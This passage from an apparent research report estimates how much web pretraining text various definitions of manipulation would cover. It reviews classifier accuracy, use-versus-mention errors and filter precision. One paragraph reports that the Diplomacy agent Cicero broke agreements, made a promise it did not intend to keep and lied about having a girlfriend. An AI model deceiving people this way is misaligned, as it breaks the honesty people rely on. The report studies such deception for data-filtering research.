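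*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi) describes a competition that used 9,557 posts from Ukrainian Telegram channels, which media experts labelled for ten manipulation techniques. The competition counted persuasive tactics as manipulation if they lacked clear factual support. In effect, a filter using this definition would keep political text that backs its emotional appeals with facts.

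The best of the 22 teams that submitted systems had an average F1 score of 0.49 across the ten techniques. Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) came second with a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and published their scores for each technique in *Hidden Persuasion*.

| Technique | Meaning | Posts in the test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Emotionally charged words | 2,959 | 0.78 |
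| Glittering generalities | Vague appeals to things everyone values | 723 | 0.64 |
| Euphoria | Rousing excitement or pride | 695 | 0.55 |
| Fear, uncertainty and doubt | Spreading vague worry | 576 | 0.53 |
| Cherry-picking | Giving only the facts that suit the author | 768 | 0.47 |
| Appeal to fear | Winning support by frightening people | 449 | 0.45 |
| Cliché | Stock phrases that discourage further thought | 695 | 0.33 |
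| Whataboutism | Answering a criticism with a counter-accusation | 235 | 0.30 |
| Straw man | Attacking a distorted version of a view | 207 | 0.29 |
| Bandwagon | Claiming that everyone else agrees | 236 | 0.22 |

Even the top score is less impressive than it looks, because about half the test posts contained loaded language and flagging every post would have scored 0.68. The classifier did worst on several of the rarest techniques, and Akhynko and colleagues emphasise the shortage of examples. But that shortage can't explain all the differences in score, because the classifier scored 0.55 on euphoria and 0.33 on cliché, though each appeared in 695 posts.

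A simpler system, which used only features such as word counts, punctuation and similarity to known manipulative phrases, averaged 0.41 across the techniques, compared with 0.45 for the full system, so most of the full system's performance didn't require much understanding of the argument. The competition's definition exempted well-supported appeals, but Akhynko and colleagues say their system looks for manipulative narratives regardless of factual support.

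People also find it hard to agree on these techniques. *UkrMeme* (2026) reports labels for 200 memes from Ukrainian sources, many of them about the war. The labellers' agreement (kappa) was 0.776 for memes with no propaganda, but the highest scores for individual techniques were 0.511 for smears and 0.506 for appeals to fear or prejudice.

Campaign speeches are therefore hard to classify. A classifier can find charged language in them, and a stronger model could probably identify most appeals to fear. But the exemption depends on whether the danger is real, and a true flood warning can use the same words as a false one. Even when a labeller applies the exemption carefully, it can excuse a demagogue who cites a statistic but not a protester whose placard has no room for one.

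The Telegram scores are also weak evidence of how often a filter would remove ordinary opinion writing, because 68% of the posts in that collection were manipulative and the posts came from channels covering a war. A developer would need a separate test on newspaper columns, party manifestos and letters to the editor, with the errors broken down by political side. A filter that removed one party's speeches more often than another's would skew what the model learns about politics, even if its average error rate looked acceptable.

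### Negotiation

Carson argues that hardened negotiators don't promise each other the truth. On that basis, a labelling guide could exempt bluffs from removal in settings where everyone accepts them, such as poker, market haggling or talks between experienced dealers.

The board game Diplomacy is the clearest setting for studying deception in negotiation. Seven players, each controlling a country on a map of Europe, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any promise can turn out to be false. In a 2020 project, Denis Peskov and colleagues had players mark whether each message was a lie as they sent it. The twelve games contain 17,289 messages, of which 842 are lies. These labels are easier to trust than those in most deception research because they come from the senders, the only people who know whether they were lying.

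Diplomacy games are easy to exempt as a whole because their messages discuss distinctive moves, such as sending an army to Burgundy, but the lies within them are much harder to find. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the text of each message, the position on the board and the moves that a strong Diplomacy program predicted. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, the model did only slightly better than guessing. It caught 55% of the lies but also flagged 412 truthful messages, or 45% of them.

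Their own system did better by working out who would gain from a lie. It starts from a proposal in which the sender asks the recipient to make a move r′ and promises to make a move s′ in return. The recipient would otherwise have made move r, and a treacherous sender would actually make move s. The Diplomacy program Cicero, built by Meta, estimates how well each combination of moves would turn out for the recipient (R) and the sender (S). The system then calculates three numbers:

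- **Bait** = R(r′, s′) − R(r, s′), which is what the recipient seems to gain by agreeing if the sender keeps the promise.
- **Switch** = R(r′, s′) − R(r′, s), which is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it.
- **Edge** = S(r′, s) − S(r, s), which is what a treacherous sender gains because the recipient agreed.

A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. Of the 20 messages it flagged, 19 were lies, a precision of 95%. But it missed the other 61 lies, and in 41 of those the system had found no explicit proposal to evaluate. When Wongkamjan and colleagues ran the classifier on a larger collection of games, human reviewers confirmed about 73% of the messages it flagged.

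So lies in a negotiation can be detectable if the detector is given information about what each side stands to win. The house seller's equivalent of the board would be her finances, her other enquiries and her plans if the sale fell through, none of which appear on a web page that contains her message.

People who know that lying is allowed aren't reliable labellers. In the Diplomacy games described in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), human players marked 45 of their messages to other humans as lies, but the recipients suspected 162. They were even more suspicious of Cicero, an AI player, and thought 14.4% of its messages were lies.

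Cicero is also an early example of filtering deception out of training data. Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of the game messages and taught it to send messages that matched its planned moves. Peter Park and colleagues examined its games in a 2023 survey, also called *AI Deception*, and still found broken agreements, a promise it never meant to keep and a lie implying it had a girlfriend. This suggests that a system can learn or work out how to deceive from data that its developers have tried to make honest, though it isn't a clean test of a pretraining filter because Cicero was choosing moves to win a game that rewards betrayal.

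A developer will have to choose a policy for most negotiation text without knowing which messages are bluffs. Keeping claims about rival offers seems better than removing them, since honest sellers make them too and a model learns very little from such a claim itself.

### History and the use of other people's words

A historian who reprints a propaganda leaflet is showing it to readers, not trying to persuade them of its message. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. A labelling guide could exempt history by telling labellers to keep documents that only quote, report or explain manipulative text.

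Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models could distinguish using a statement from mentioning it. They paired each hateful or false statement with a reply that argued against it. For example, a false statement might call a vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply would repeat those words to correct them. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest phrase shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

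When asked directly whether each text used or mentioned the offending language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It made fewer mistakes when asked only whether the text was hateful or false, but it still wrongly flagged about one reply in ten. It was more likely to wrongly flag replies that it had mistaken for use (15.8%) than those it had recognised as mention (4.5%).

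An older, much smaller fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the corrections as misinformation. This is worrying for pretraining filters, which would normally rely on a small classifier. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that another moderation model, WildGuard, labelled all the examples of slurs reclaimed by members of a group as harmful requests, although none of the texts was a request.

Gligorić and colleagues then defined use and mention in GPT-4's prompt. They also explained that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step.

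| GPT-4's results | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies wrongly flagged, ordinary prompt | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Replies wrongly flagged, after teaching | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful statements caught, ordinary prompt | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmful statements caught, after teaching | 77.6% | 89.6% |

Teaching GPT-4 the distinction removed most of the false alarms on hate speech and more than half of those on misinformation, but it also lowered recall by two or three percentage points. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably need less help. A developer could use the longer prompt to label training examples for a small classifier, but the classifier might not learn the distinction from them.

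History books quote sources verbatim and keep a neutral tone, and both features made errors more likely in these experiments. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and only 10% of the others, even though quotation marks can show that the words belong to someone else. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people tend to quote the most extreme language verbatim. The models made fewer mistakes when the writer strongly condemned the quoted claim, with words such as "lies" or "fake", but historians often don't say that a wartime leaflet was misleading.

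If an online archive puts the leaflet and the historian's introduction on separate pages, the text on the leaflet's page is identical to the original propaganda. An extremist site can also surround the leaflet with approving commentary, so the exemption should depend on the content of the commentary, not just its presence.

Some historical writing is itself propaganda. The SemEval organisers cite Julius Caesar's book on the Gallic War, which he presented as a factual report but scholars now regard as propaganda to advance his career. A labeller who applied the rule strictly would remove one of the most widely read books in Latin. Exempting old books would require deciding how old a book must be.

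### Psychology, warnings and instructions

A textbook chapter on anchoring describes manipulation without manipulating the reader, so the same exemption seems to apply. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a pretraining filter around this idea in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sorting web pages into three classes. "Toxic" pages, such as a detailed guide to financial fraud, promote or commit a harm. "Topical" pages, such as one about cybersecurity awareness, discuss a harm in a neutral or educational way. "Safe" pages are unrelated to any harm. A filter can then remove the Toxic pages and keep the Topical ones.

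The scheme covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, "ideological harm" such as misinformation and radicalisation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Manipulation isn't one of them, but it could be a sixth without changing the three classes. The phishing email and the guide to controlling a partner would be Toxic, and the anchoring chapter and the history book would be Topical.

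Mendu and colleagues first wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o and checked it against 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. The experts agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.77. With GPT-4o, the prompt found 79% of the Toxic pages with a precision of 87%. The same prompt found 55% of them with Gemini 2 Flash and only 3% with a version of DeepSeek-R1, so a developer can't assume that a definition tuned on one model will work as well with another.

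HarmFormer is a classifier with 149 million parameters, trained on GPT-4o's labels, that reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page. Its overall F1 score for Toxic pages was 0.85, but results varied widely between harms.

| Harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
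| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

These scores measure how closely HarmFormer matched GPT-4o's labels, not how often it agreed with people. Most of its false positives were pages that reported an incident, for example by quoting a hateful statement without endorsing it, even though the scheme is meant to distinguish such pages from harmful ones. Pornography is easy to recognise from its vocabulary, and few people write it to inform. Manipulation is much more like ideological harm, so an F1 of around 0.6 is a more realistic starting point for a manipulation filter than 0.85.

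In psychology, explaining a technique can be nearly the same as teaching it. A textbook might describe anchoring, the finding that people who see a high number first make higher estimates. Any reader could then work out the advice "Name a high number first." The narrowed technique rule removes text that gives such advice, including columns that tell job applicants how to negotiate a salary. A developer who wants those columns could leave anchoring off the list, or restrict the rule to advice that would harm the other person.

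The guide to isolating a partner has a close counterpart too. A charity for victims of abuse may list the same tactics, in the same order, as warning signs: criticising a partner's friends, checking her phone and taking charge of her money. The grammar usually differs, because the guide is written as instructions for using the tactics and the charity's page as a description of what a partner may be doing to the reader. A modern classifier could probably learn this difference, but keeping the charity's page also keeps most of the information in the guide. Exempting such pages therefore makes more sense for a developer who wants to reduce encouragement to manipulate in the training data than for one who wants to remove information about how to do it.

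### Testing with matched pairs

These exemptions are of little use until someone checks that the classifier applies them, and an ordinary test set may not show whether it does. If all the manipulative examples are phishing emails and all the harmless ones are recipes, a classifier that only detects mentions of banks can get a perfect score.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, found an extreme case in a collection of comments in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Someone had replaced the slurs with placeholders before releasing the data, and the placeholders appeared only in the misogynistic comments. A rule that checked only for placeholders therefore classified every comment correctly. Even without that clue, simple classifiers were almost perfect when variations on the same sentence appeared in both the training and test data. When Yadav and Bhardwaj kept all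 variations of a sentence together in one set or the other, average F1 scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93.

They then built a test from matched pairs. In one pair, the first sentence reports that a woman was called a slur, which they count as misogynistic, and the second says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly:

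pair consistency = pairs with both labels correct / all pairs

On the 72 pairs of this kind, the best of five simple classifiers reached 93% accuracy but only 82% pair consistency. It recognised all the sentences that condemned a slur but missed 14 of the 72 that used one. A large language model labelled the whole test correctly, but it had helped write the test, and all the sentences followed a few templates. Its result shows that the pairs make sense, but not how well the model would do on real comments.

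Developers could build the same kind of test for manipulation. For each kind of writing, they would collect pairs of texts that share as much wording as possible but differ in purpose, then check that no crude rule, such as looking for quotation marks, can separate them. Pairs based on the same original text should stay together, either in the training data or in the test. Developers should run the classifier with the threshold and text length they plan to use on the corpus.

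The phishing email shows how a pair would work. The first passage is the email itself: "Your account will close on Friday unless you confirm your password." The second comes from a thriller:

> Marta found the message on her brother's phone. "Your account will close on Friday unless you confirm your password." He had typed in his password an hour earlier.

The labelling guide says to remove the phishing email and keep the thriller. Suppose the classifier scores them 0.94 and 0.71, and the threshold for removal is 0.5. The classifier catches the phishing email, so its recall looks fine, but it also removes the thriller and so fails the pair. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would fix this pair, but it would also let through any real phishing email that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

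The team could then vary the passages to see what the classifier relies on. If removing the quotation marks from the thriller raises its score to 0.9, the classifier is relying on punctuation. If adding a sentence of story to a real phishing email lowers its score, a scam with a story will get through. Moving the email further from the narration is also a useful test. An input of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, will usually include some of the story around a short email, but if a history book reprints a leaflet at length, the input may include only the leaflet.

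With 100 such pairs, a classifier might flag 95 of the emails and 20 of the thriller passages. Its accuracy would be 87.5%, and its pair consistency would be between 75% and 80%, depending on how many of the errors fell in the same pairs. A classifier that ignored the story would give both passages in each pair the same label, so its accuracy would be 50% but its pair consistency would be zero.

The team should report recall and false positive rates separately for each kind of writing, because an average can hide very large differences. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which language models looked for hidden aims in text that other language models wrote.

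| Model | Commercial manipulation: recall | False positive rate | Political manipulation: recall | False positive rate | Emotional manipulation: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 31% | 100% | 88% | 90% | 13% |
| o3 | 38% | 12% | 93% | 34% | 75% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 53% | 98% | 6% | 86% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 was excellent on political text but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless commercial examples. GPT-4.1 had roughly the opposite problem. A developer who tested only political or only commercial text could easily have picked the wrong model for the other kind.

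Matched pairs are deliberately difficult, so a developer can't use them to estimate what share of the whole corpus a filter would wrongly remove. That estimate requires a random sample of ordinary pages. The size of a test also matters, because a classifier that wrongly flags none of 300 harmless passages could still have a false positive rate as high as about 1% on such passages.

The eight passages suggest the pairs below. The last column is a judgement based on the experiments above, since nobody seems to have run this test on a manipulation filter.

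| Remove | Keep | What differs | Can a classifier separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | The same email in a thriller | The story around it | Probably, if it sees the story |
| False "only 3 left" | True "only 3 left" | The stock | No |
| Speech that invents a danger | Speech that warns of a real one | The facts | Only by checking them |
| Bluff about a rival offer | Honest report of a rival offer | Whether the rival exists | No |
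| Propaganda leaflet | History book that reprints it | The historian's commentary | Probably, if the commentary is close by |
| Advice on exploiting anchoring | Textbook chapter on anchoring | Whether it gives instructions | Often, but the two overlap |
| Guide to controlling a partner | Charity's list of warning signs | Who does what to whom | Probably |

For the shop page and the bluff, more training examples would only teach the classifier to guess. If labellers researched some of the shops and marked the false notices as manipulative, the classifier would learn to rely on anything else those pages had in common, such as cheap products or poor spelling. A better approach is to leave such pairs out of the training data and write one decision for both versions into the labelling guide. That decision should depend partly on how many pages of each kind the corpus contains.

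## How much ordinary text each definition would cover

Suppose a developer had a perfect classifier that applied a written definition to every page without a mistake. The filter would still remove everything the definition covered, including text the developer never meant to lose:

coverage = sum over all formats of (format's share of the corpus × fraction of that format that meets the definition)

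A format is a kind of page, such as a product page or a personal blog. Researchers have measured each format's share of the text fairly well, but there is very little data on what fraction of each format a definition would cover. Most of the estimates below therefore combine a measured share with an assumed fraction.

### The make-up of a web corpus

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of English web text by format and by topic, with 24 categories for each. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after simple rules had removed junk and duplicates. Llama-3.1-405B labelled about 80,000 pages, and a much smaller classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. The classifier agreed with Llama about 92% of the time on pages where Llama was confident of the format.

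| Format | Share of tokens | Contents that matter for a manipulation filter |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | Experiences and opinions |
| Product pages | 11.5% | Descriptions and promotion, including "only 3 left" |
| News articles | 9.0% | Reporting on current events |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | Arguments, advice, insults |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | Editorials, essays, memoirs |
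| Tutorials | 3.6% | Instructions of every kind, mostly harmless |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | Press releases, company blogs |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | Research papers and theses |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5% | Interviews and speeches |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | Keyword stuffing, short ads, pages with no apparent purpose |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | Stories, novels, poems, song lyrics |
| User reviews | 1.9% | Honest and fake reviews |
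| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | Self-description and self-promotion |
| The other 11 formats | About 22% | Content listings, encyclopedia articles, legal notices and others |

Creative writing is a small part of the problem. A filter that wrongly removed every story and poem would lose 1.9% of this corpus, while one that removed every product page would lose six times as much. Personal blogs matter most because they are common and varied. If a definition covered one blog in ten, a filter using it would remove more text than one that removed all the creative writing.

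The "spam and ads" category is a poor measure of fraud because it includes honest advertisements and pages that are merely useless. Phishing emails may hardly appear in such a corpus. Scammers send them privately, so most copies on public web pages are probably in warnings that quote them.

By topic, 7.9% of the text is labeled politics, 4.9% literature, 3.1% crime and law, and a little over 2% history. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were nearly independent, so multiplying a topic's share by a format's share gives a rough estimate of how much text has both. Political personal blogs, for instance, should be about 1.8% of the corpus (22.9% × 7.9%). These shares describe text with only basic cleaning, and the quality filters that many developers add would change them.

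### How much of the web is trying to persuade

Linguists sort texts by register, the situation and purpose a text is written for. One register, "informational persuasion", consists mainly of advertisements and commercial sites. In *Beyond the English Web*, Repo, Skantsi and colleagues (2021) compared four hand-labelled collections of web pages and found very different amounts of informational persuasion in them.

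| Share of documents | English | Swedish | Finnish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational persuasion | 2.75% | 16.82% | 20.04% | 24.15% |
| Opinion | 16.23% | 6.60% | 15.23% | 6.33% |
| The two together | 19.0% | 23.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% |
| Informational persuasion, as a share of words | 2.7% | 14.9% | 8.5% | 11.2% |

The first two rows are measured, and the others are calculated from the published counts and average lengths. Repo and colleagues think the differences between languages may reflect how the collections were put together, so the figures don't show that French websites advertise nine times as much as English ones. The French and Swedish pages are random samples from Common Crawl, while the English collection was designed to represent the searchable web.

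Labelling probably contributes too. The English, French and Swedish collections allow a page to belong to several registers, and 12 to 14% of their pages do. The Finnish collection has no such hybrids, so a page that both informs and sells has to count as one or the other. The labellers may also have differed on when describing a product becomes promoting it. When Repo and colleagues trained a classifier on the English pages and tested it on the French and Finnish ones, it classified about half of the persuasive pages as informational description. This may be partly because the English collection contains so few persuasive examples.

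Document length also matters, because a language model learns from tokens, not documents. Persuasive pages in the French and Finnish collections are less than half as long as the average page. When the share is counted by words instead of documents, the persuasive share of the French collection falls from 24% to 11%, and the Swedish collection has the highest share, at 15%.

The strongest evidence that language is not the main cause comes from HPLT, a much larger, lightly cleaned English corpus. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's register labels for this corpus. About 421 billion tokens are labelled informational persuasion, and the nine main registers add up to roughly 2,849 billion, so persuasion makes up about 15%, over five times the figure for the older English collection. This share is inferred, because a document can have several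 labels or none. It is fairly close to the 18.8% implied by the format labels in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, which counts product pages, spam and ads, organisations' news and their "about" pages.

Neither system separates gentle promotion from hard selling. A newer one does. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small language models to rate documents on 18 properties, including five levels of commercial bias:

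- "None" is for objective text, such as an academic paper.
- "Minimal" text mentions products but stays balanced.
- "Moderate" text mixes promotion with useful information, as many company blogs do.
- "Heavy" text is mainly promotional and uses marketing language and persuasive techniques.
- "Pure marketing" has no real value apart from promotion.

The released ratings cover just over three billion documents, though relatively few are English web pages. The distributions are presented as charts, but a developer could use the ratings to count the documents at each level. Commercial bias is reported to be one of the two properties that vary most across six European languages, even though the same software collected and cleaned the text. Heavily commercial pages were also found in the "high" quality tier of Nemotron-CC, an English corpus, so an ordinary quality score doesn't reliably remove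 marketing.

The models behind these ratings were tested against labels from Gemini 3 Pro rather than from people, and trained mostly on labels from other large language models. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that all these models may share the same errors. The scale also measures commercial interest rather than trickery, so an honest sales page can count as pure marketing, while the guide to controlling a partner and the campaign speech would probably score "none" because they sell nothing.

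### Stories that are not fiction

A developer who wants to exempt fiction could exempt narrative instead, which is much easier to define by its features, but the exemption would also cover accounts of real events. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) treats narrative as a matter of degree. Its classifiers score a passage on features such as whether it presents events from someone's point of view, how vividly it describes a place, and whether one event causes another, none of which depends on whether the events happened.

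The team applied the classifiers to about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and called the result NarraDolma. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections all scored high for presenting events from a character's point of view. Creative writing makes up 1.9% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, while the other three formats make up 33.1%. Exempting narrative from a filter could therefore protect far more text than exempting only fiction, and the protected text could include a fraudster's story about a dying relative's fortune.

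NarraDolma doesn't show how much of the web is narrative. Johnson and colleagues deliberately took about three quarters of its passages from those that an earlier classifier had scored as likely narrative, and they warn that its proportions don't apply to Dolma as a whole. In the register collections, 36% of the English documents fall under "narrative", but that category consists largely of news and blogs. Using 36% as the share of fiction would overstate it by a factor of nearly 20.

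Format labels wouldn't solve this problem either. Creative writing in NarraDolma varied about as much in its narrative features as the whole collection did, perhaps because a thriller chapter and a short poem have little in common.

### News scripted by a state

Propaganda is usually hard to count because someone has to judge each text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) avoids most of those judgments by starting from text of known origin. It uses 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. It then searches the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long runs of the same words.

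More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword.

A filter for this text would remove 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall, but almost a quarter of what the model could read for some political terms. Whether that is a loss or the purpose of the filter depends on the developer. Blocking known government and news domains would catch only 12% of the matching documents, because the rest had spread to other sites.

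The 1.64% is a measurement of matching pages, not of deceptive text. It could overstate the amount of deceptive text, because some matching pages may quote a script to report or criticise it, and some scripts may be accurate. It could also understate it, because the two collections cover only some of the ways the Chinese state shapes what people write, and other countries produce this kind of text too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles from across the world.

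Even if a definition covers very little text, that text can affect a model. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model with little Chinese in its training data, further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect.

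### Five definitions, from narrow to broad

The table applies these shares to five definitions. "Measured" means someone counted the text. "Inferred" means the figure follows from measured shares and a stated assumption. "Unknown" means the deciding fraction is a guess, and the range shows only what that guess implies. Percentages are of tokens in English web text unless otherwise noted.

| Definition | Coverage | Status | Calculation |
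|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals for abuse or fraud | About 0.03% | Unknown | Blogs, comments and tutorials (34.8%) × 1 in 1,000 |
| Text that deceives its reader, low guess | 0.4% | Unknown | 10% of spam and ads + 1% of product pages + 5% of reviews = 0.22 + 0.115 + 0.095 |
| Text that deceives its reader, high guess | 3.5% | Unknown | 50% of spam and ads + 10% of product pages + 20% of reviews + 2% of blogs, comments and both kinds of news = 1.1 + 1.15 + 0.38 + 0.87 |
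| Text that uses a listed technique, short list | 5% | Inferred | One fifth of promotional and political text (25.2%) |
| Text that uses a listed technique, long list | 40% | Inferred | All promotional and political text (25.2%) + half of other blogs and comments (14.4%) |
| All persuasive text, by tokens | 29% | Inferred | (421 + 416) / 2,849 billion tokens, adding HPLT's persuasion and opinion |
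| All persuasive text, by documents | 19–35% | Measured | Persuasion + opinion in the four register collections |
| All text that depicts or discusses manipulation | 8–37% | Ceiling inferred, rest unknown | One fifth to all of seven topics (35.9%) + creative writing on other topics (1.2%) |

Manuals are the only target that is almost certainly rare. A guess of one in 1,000 is probably too high, because most blogs are about subjects such as holidays and most tutorials are recipes or software instructions. A developer who removed only these manuals would lose almost no ordinary text. The figure would be hard to check by reading, because even if a random sample of 30,000 pages contained no manuals, the true share could still be as high as about 0.01%.

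Deceptive text is harder to estimate. The high guess is about eight times the low one, and reading more pages wouldn't show which is closer, because an honest "only 3 left" looks the same as a false one. For the same reason, no classifier can apply the definition. If one could, and the true share is within that range, it would remove less than the 8.42% of the main corpus that the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed, which is little enough to be practical.

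The estimate for the technique rule starts with the 18.8% of text in promotional formats and the 7.9% about politics, which together make up 25.2% after subtracting the expected overlap (18.8% × 7.9%, or 1.5%). For a list confined to threats, guilt trips and urgent deadlines, 5% might be reasonable. A list that includes exaggeration and emotionally loaded words would cover nearly all the promotional and political text, judging by how often such techniques appeared in the news articles that Piskorski and colleagues labelled. The estimate that it would also cover half of other blogs and comments is a guess, based on the fact that people do exaggerate in blogs.

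The long list covers more text than "all persuasive text", even though it is supposedly the narrower definition, because one sentence is enough for a whole page to count. A travel diary isn't persuasive writing, but it may contain a line that flatters the reader or plays on the fear of missing out. If that line is 20 words long and the diary is 1,000, deleting the page removes 50 times as much text as deleting only the line. A filter that cut individual passages would remove far less text but leave gaps in what remained.

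The developer can at least measure how much text this definition covers, since techniques are visible on the page. Suppose a labeller finds a listed technique on 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen product pages, which is 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If those 200 pages are of average length, product pages with a listed technique make up 11.5% × 20%, or 2.3%, of the corpus, give or take 0.3 points. Repeating this for the ten largest formats would replace most of the guesses in the table. It would take about 10,000 labels, twice the number of dialogues in the ReaMent collection.

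The estimate for persuasive text is the best supported. The share of informational persuasion varied ninefold between the register collections, but adding opinion reduces the gap to less than twofold. The combined share is also less sensitive to any disagreement among labellers about where advertising ends and opinion begins. The 29% figure could still be too low, because it leaves out some campaign speeches and pages with unclear labels, or too high, because it includes some reviews that only describe. Filtering out persuasive text would lose a developer roughly a quarter to a third of its text. Most of that text would be honest, including charity appeals, arguments for vaccination and reviews warning people about a bad landlord.

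The broadest definition covers everything that depicts or discusses manipulation. Stories depict lies, political reports discuss propaganda, and in Genesis the serpent persuades Eve to eat the fruit. The 37% ceiling counts every page on seven topics: entertainment, politics, literature, social life, religion, crime and law, and history. This overstates the total because not every such page qualifies, but the ceiling also leaves out factual pages on other topics that do. The total depends heavily on whether a single mention counts. If the rule covered only pages mainly about manipulation, the total might well be under 1%, but nobody has counted them.

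Even this definition wouldn't cover the shop page, which uses scarcity without discussing it. A developer who wanted to remove both persuasion and every depiction of manipulation would lose between 35% and 56% of the corpus if the two categories were independent. The loss would be somewhat smaller if they overlap more than that, as they probably do, since political and religious writing is often persuasive.

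### How far Skladany's ban would reach

How much text Skladany's proposed ban would cover depends heavily on how one reads it. He asks lawmakers to exclude research on behavioural economics and neuroscience, and also "information on framing effects" and similar concepts. Research is a fairly small category of text, but information about how people think can appear almost anywhere.

If the ban covers only research papers, it can remove at most 2.7% of the corpus, the share that is academic writing. No one seems to have published how much of that writing comes from the two fields. If it were 5%, the ban would remove only about 0.14% of the corpus (2.7% × 5%), but it would leave in most of the popular explanations of the same findings.

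A stricter reading would remove any page that explains one of the named concepts, including encyclopedia articles, marketing blogs and textbook chapters. The share of text this would cover is unknown. A developer could estimate part of it by searching for the more distinctive terms, but searches for ambiguous terms such as "framing" and "anchoring" would also return pages about houses and boats. A classifier could filter out most of these unrelated pages. The total would probably still be far below the 29% for persuasive text.

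Under the broadest definition, the ban would cover any text that depicts or discusses the weaknesses on Skladany's list. A blog post about putting off going to the gym describes present bias, a newspaper report on panic selling describes herd behaviour, and a parenting guide may explain how rewards and punishments affect decisions. Such text would be common in finance and business (7.5%), health (6.5%) and education and jobs (5.5%), which weren't among the seven topics above. Adding them to the earlier 35.9% gives a ceiling of 55.4% of the corpus. This excludes sport, where coaches and fans also talk about pressure.

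Skladany doesn't propose deleting all of that text. But the range from 0.14% to over half of the corpus comes from one proposal, so lawmakers would have to settle the wording before anyone could estimate how much text a law would cover.

His exceptions for medicine and education cover only separate, specialised systems, so they would do little to protect a general chatbot. He wants to exclude research on how brain regions interact, so a general model could lose papers on strokes and epilepsy even under the narrow reading. He also suggests that later bans might cover research on child development, which would remove some of the best evidence on how children learn to recognise lies.

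## What an error rate does to the corpus

Those estimates assumed a perfect classifier, but a real one misses some target text and flags some harmless text. The damage to the corpus depends on both the error rates and how rare the target text is.

### From error rates to precision

At a prevalence of 1%, a corpus of a million pages contains 10,000 pages of target text. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 9,000 of them, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless pages. It therefore removes 58,500 pages, or 5.85% of the corpus, and only about 15% of those are target text.

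If p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, the filter correctly flags a share pr of the corpus and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f. This gives:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Lowering f to 0.5% would raise precision to 65%, and lowering it to 0.1% would raise it to 90%. Better recall helps much less. If the filter caught every target page but f stayed at 5%, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%.

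The table applies the formula to several prevalences from the previous section, with recall fixed at 90%.

| Target text | Prevalence | Precision at f = 5% | At f = 0.5% | At f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals for abuse or fraud | 0.03% | 0.5% | 5% | 21% |
| Deceptive text, low guess | 0.4% | 7% | 42% | 78% |
| The example above | 1% | 15% | 65% | 90% |
| Deceptive text, high guess | 3.5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
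| All persuasive text | 29% | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |

With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a filter for manuals would remove more than 18 harmless pages for every manual it caught.

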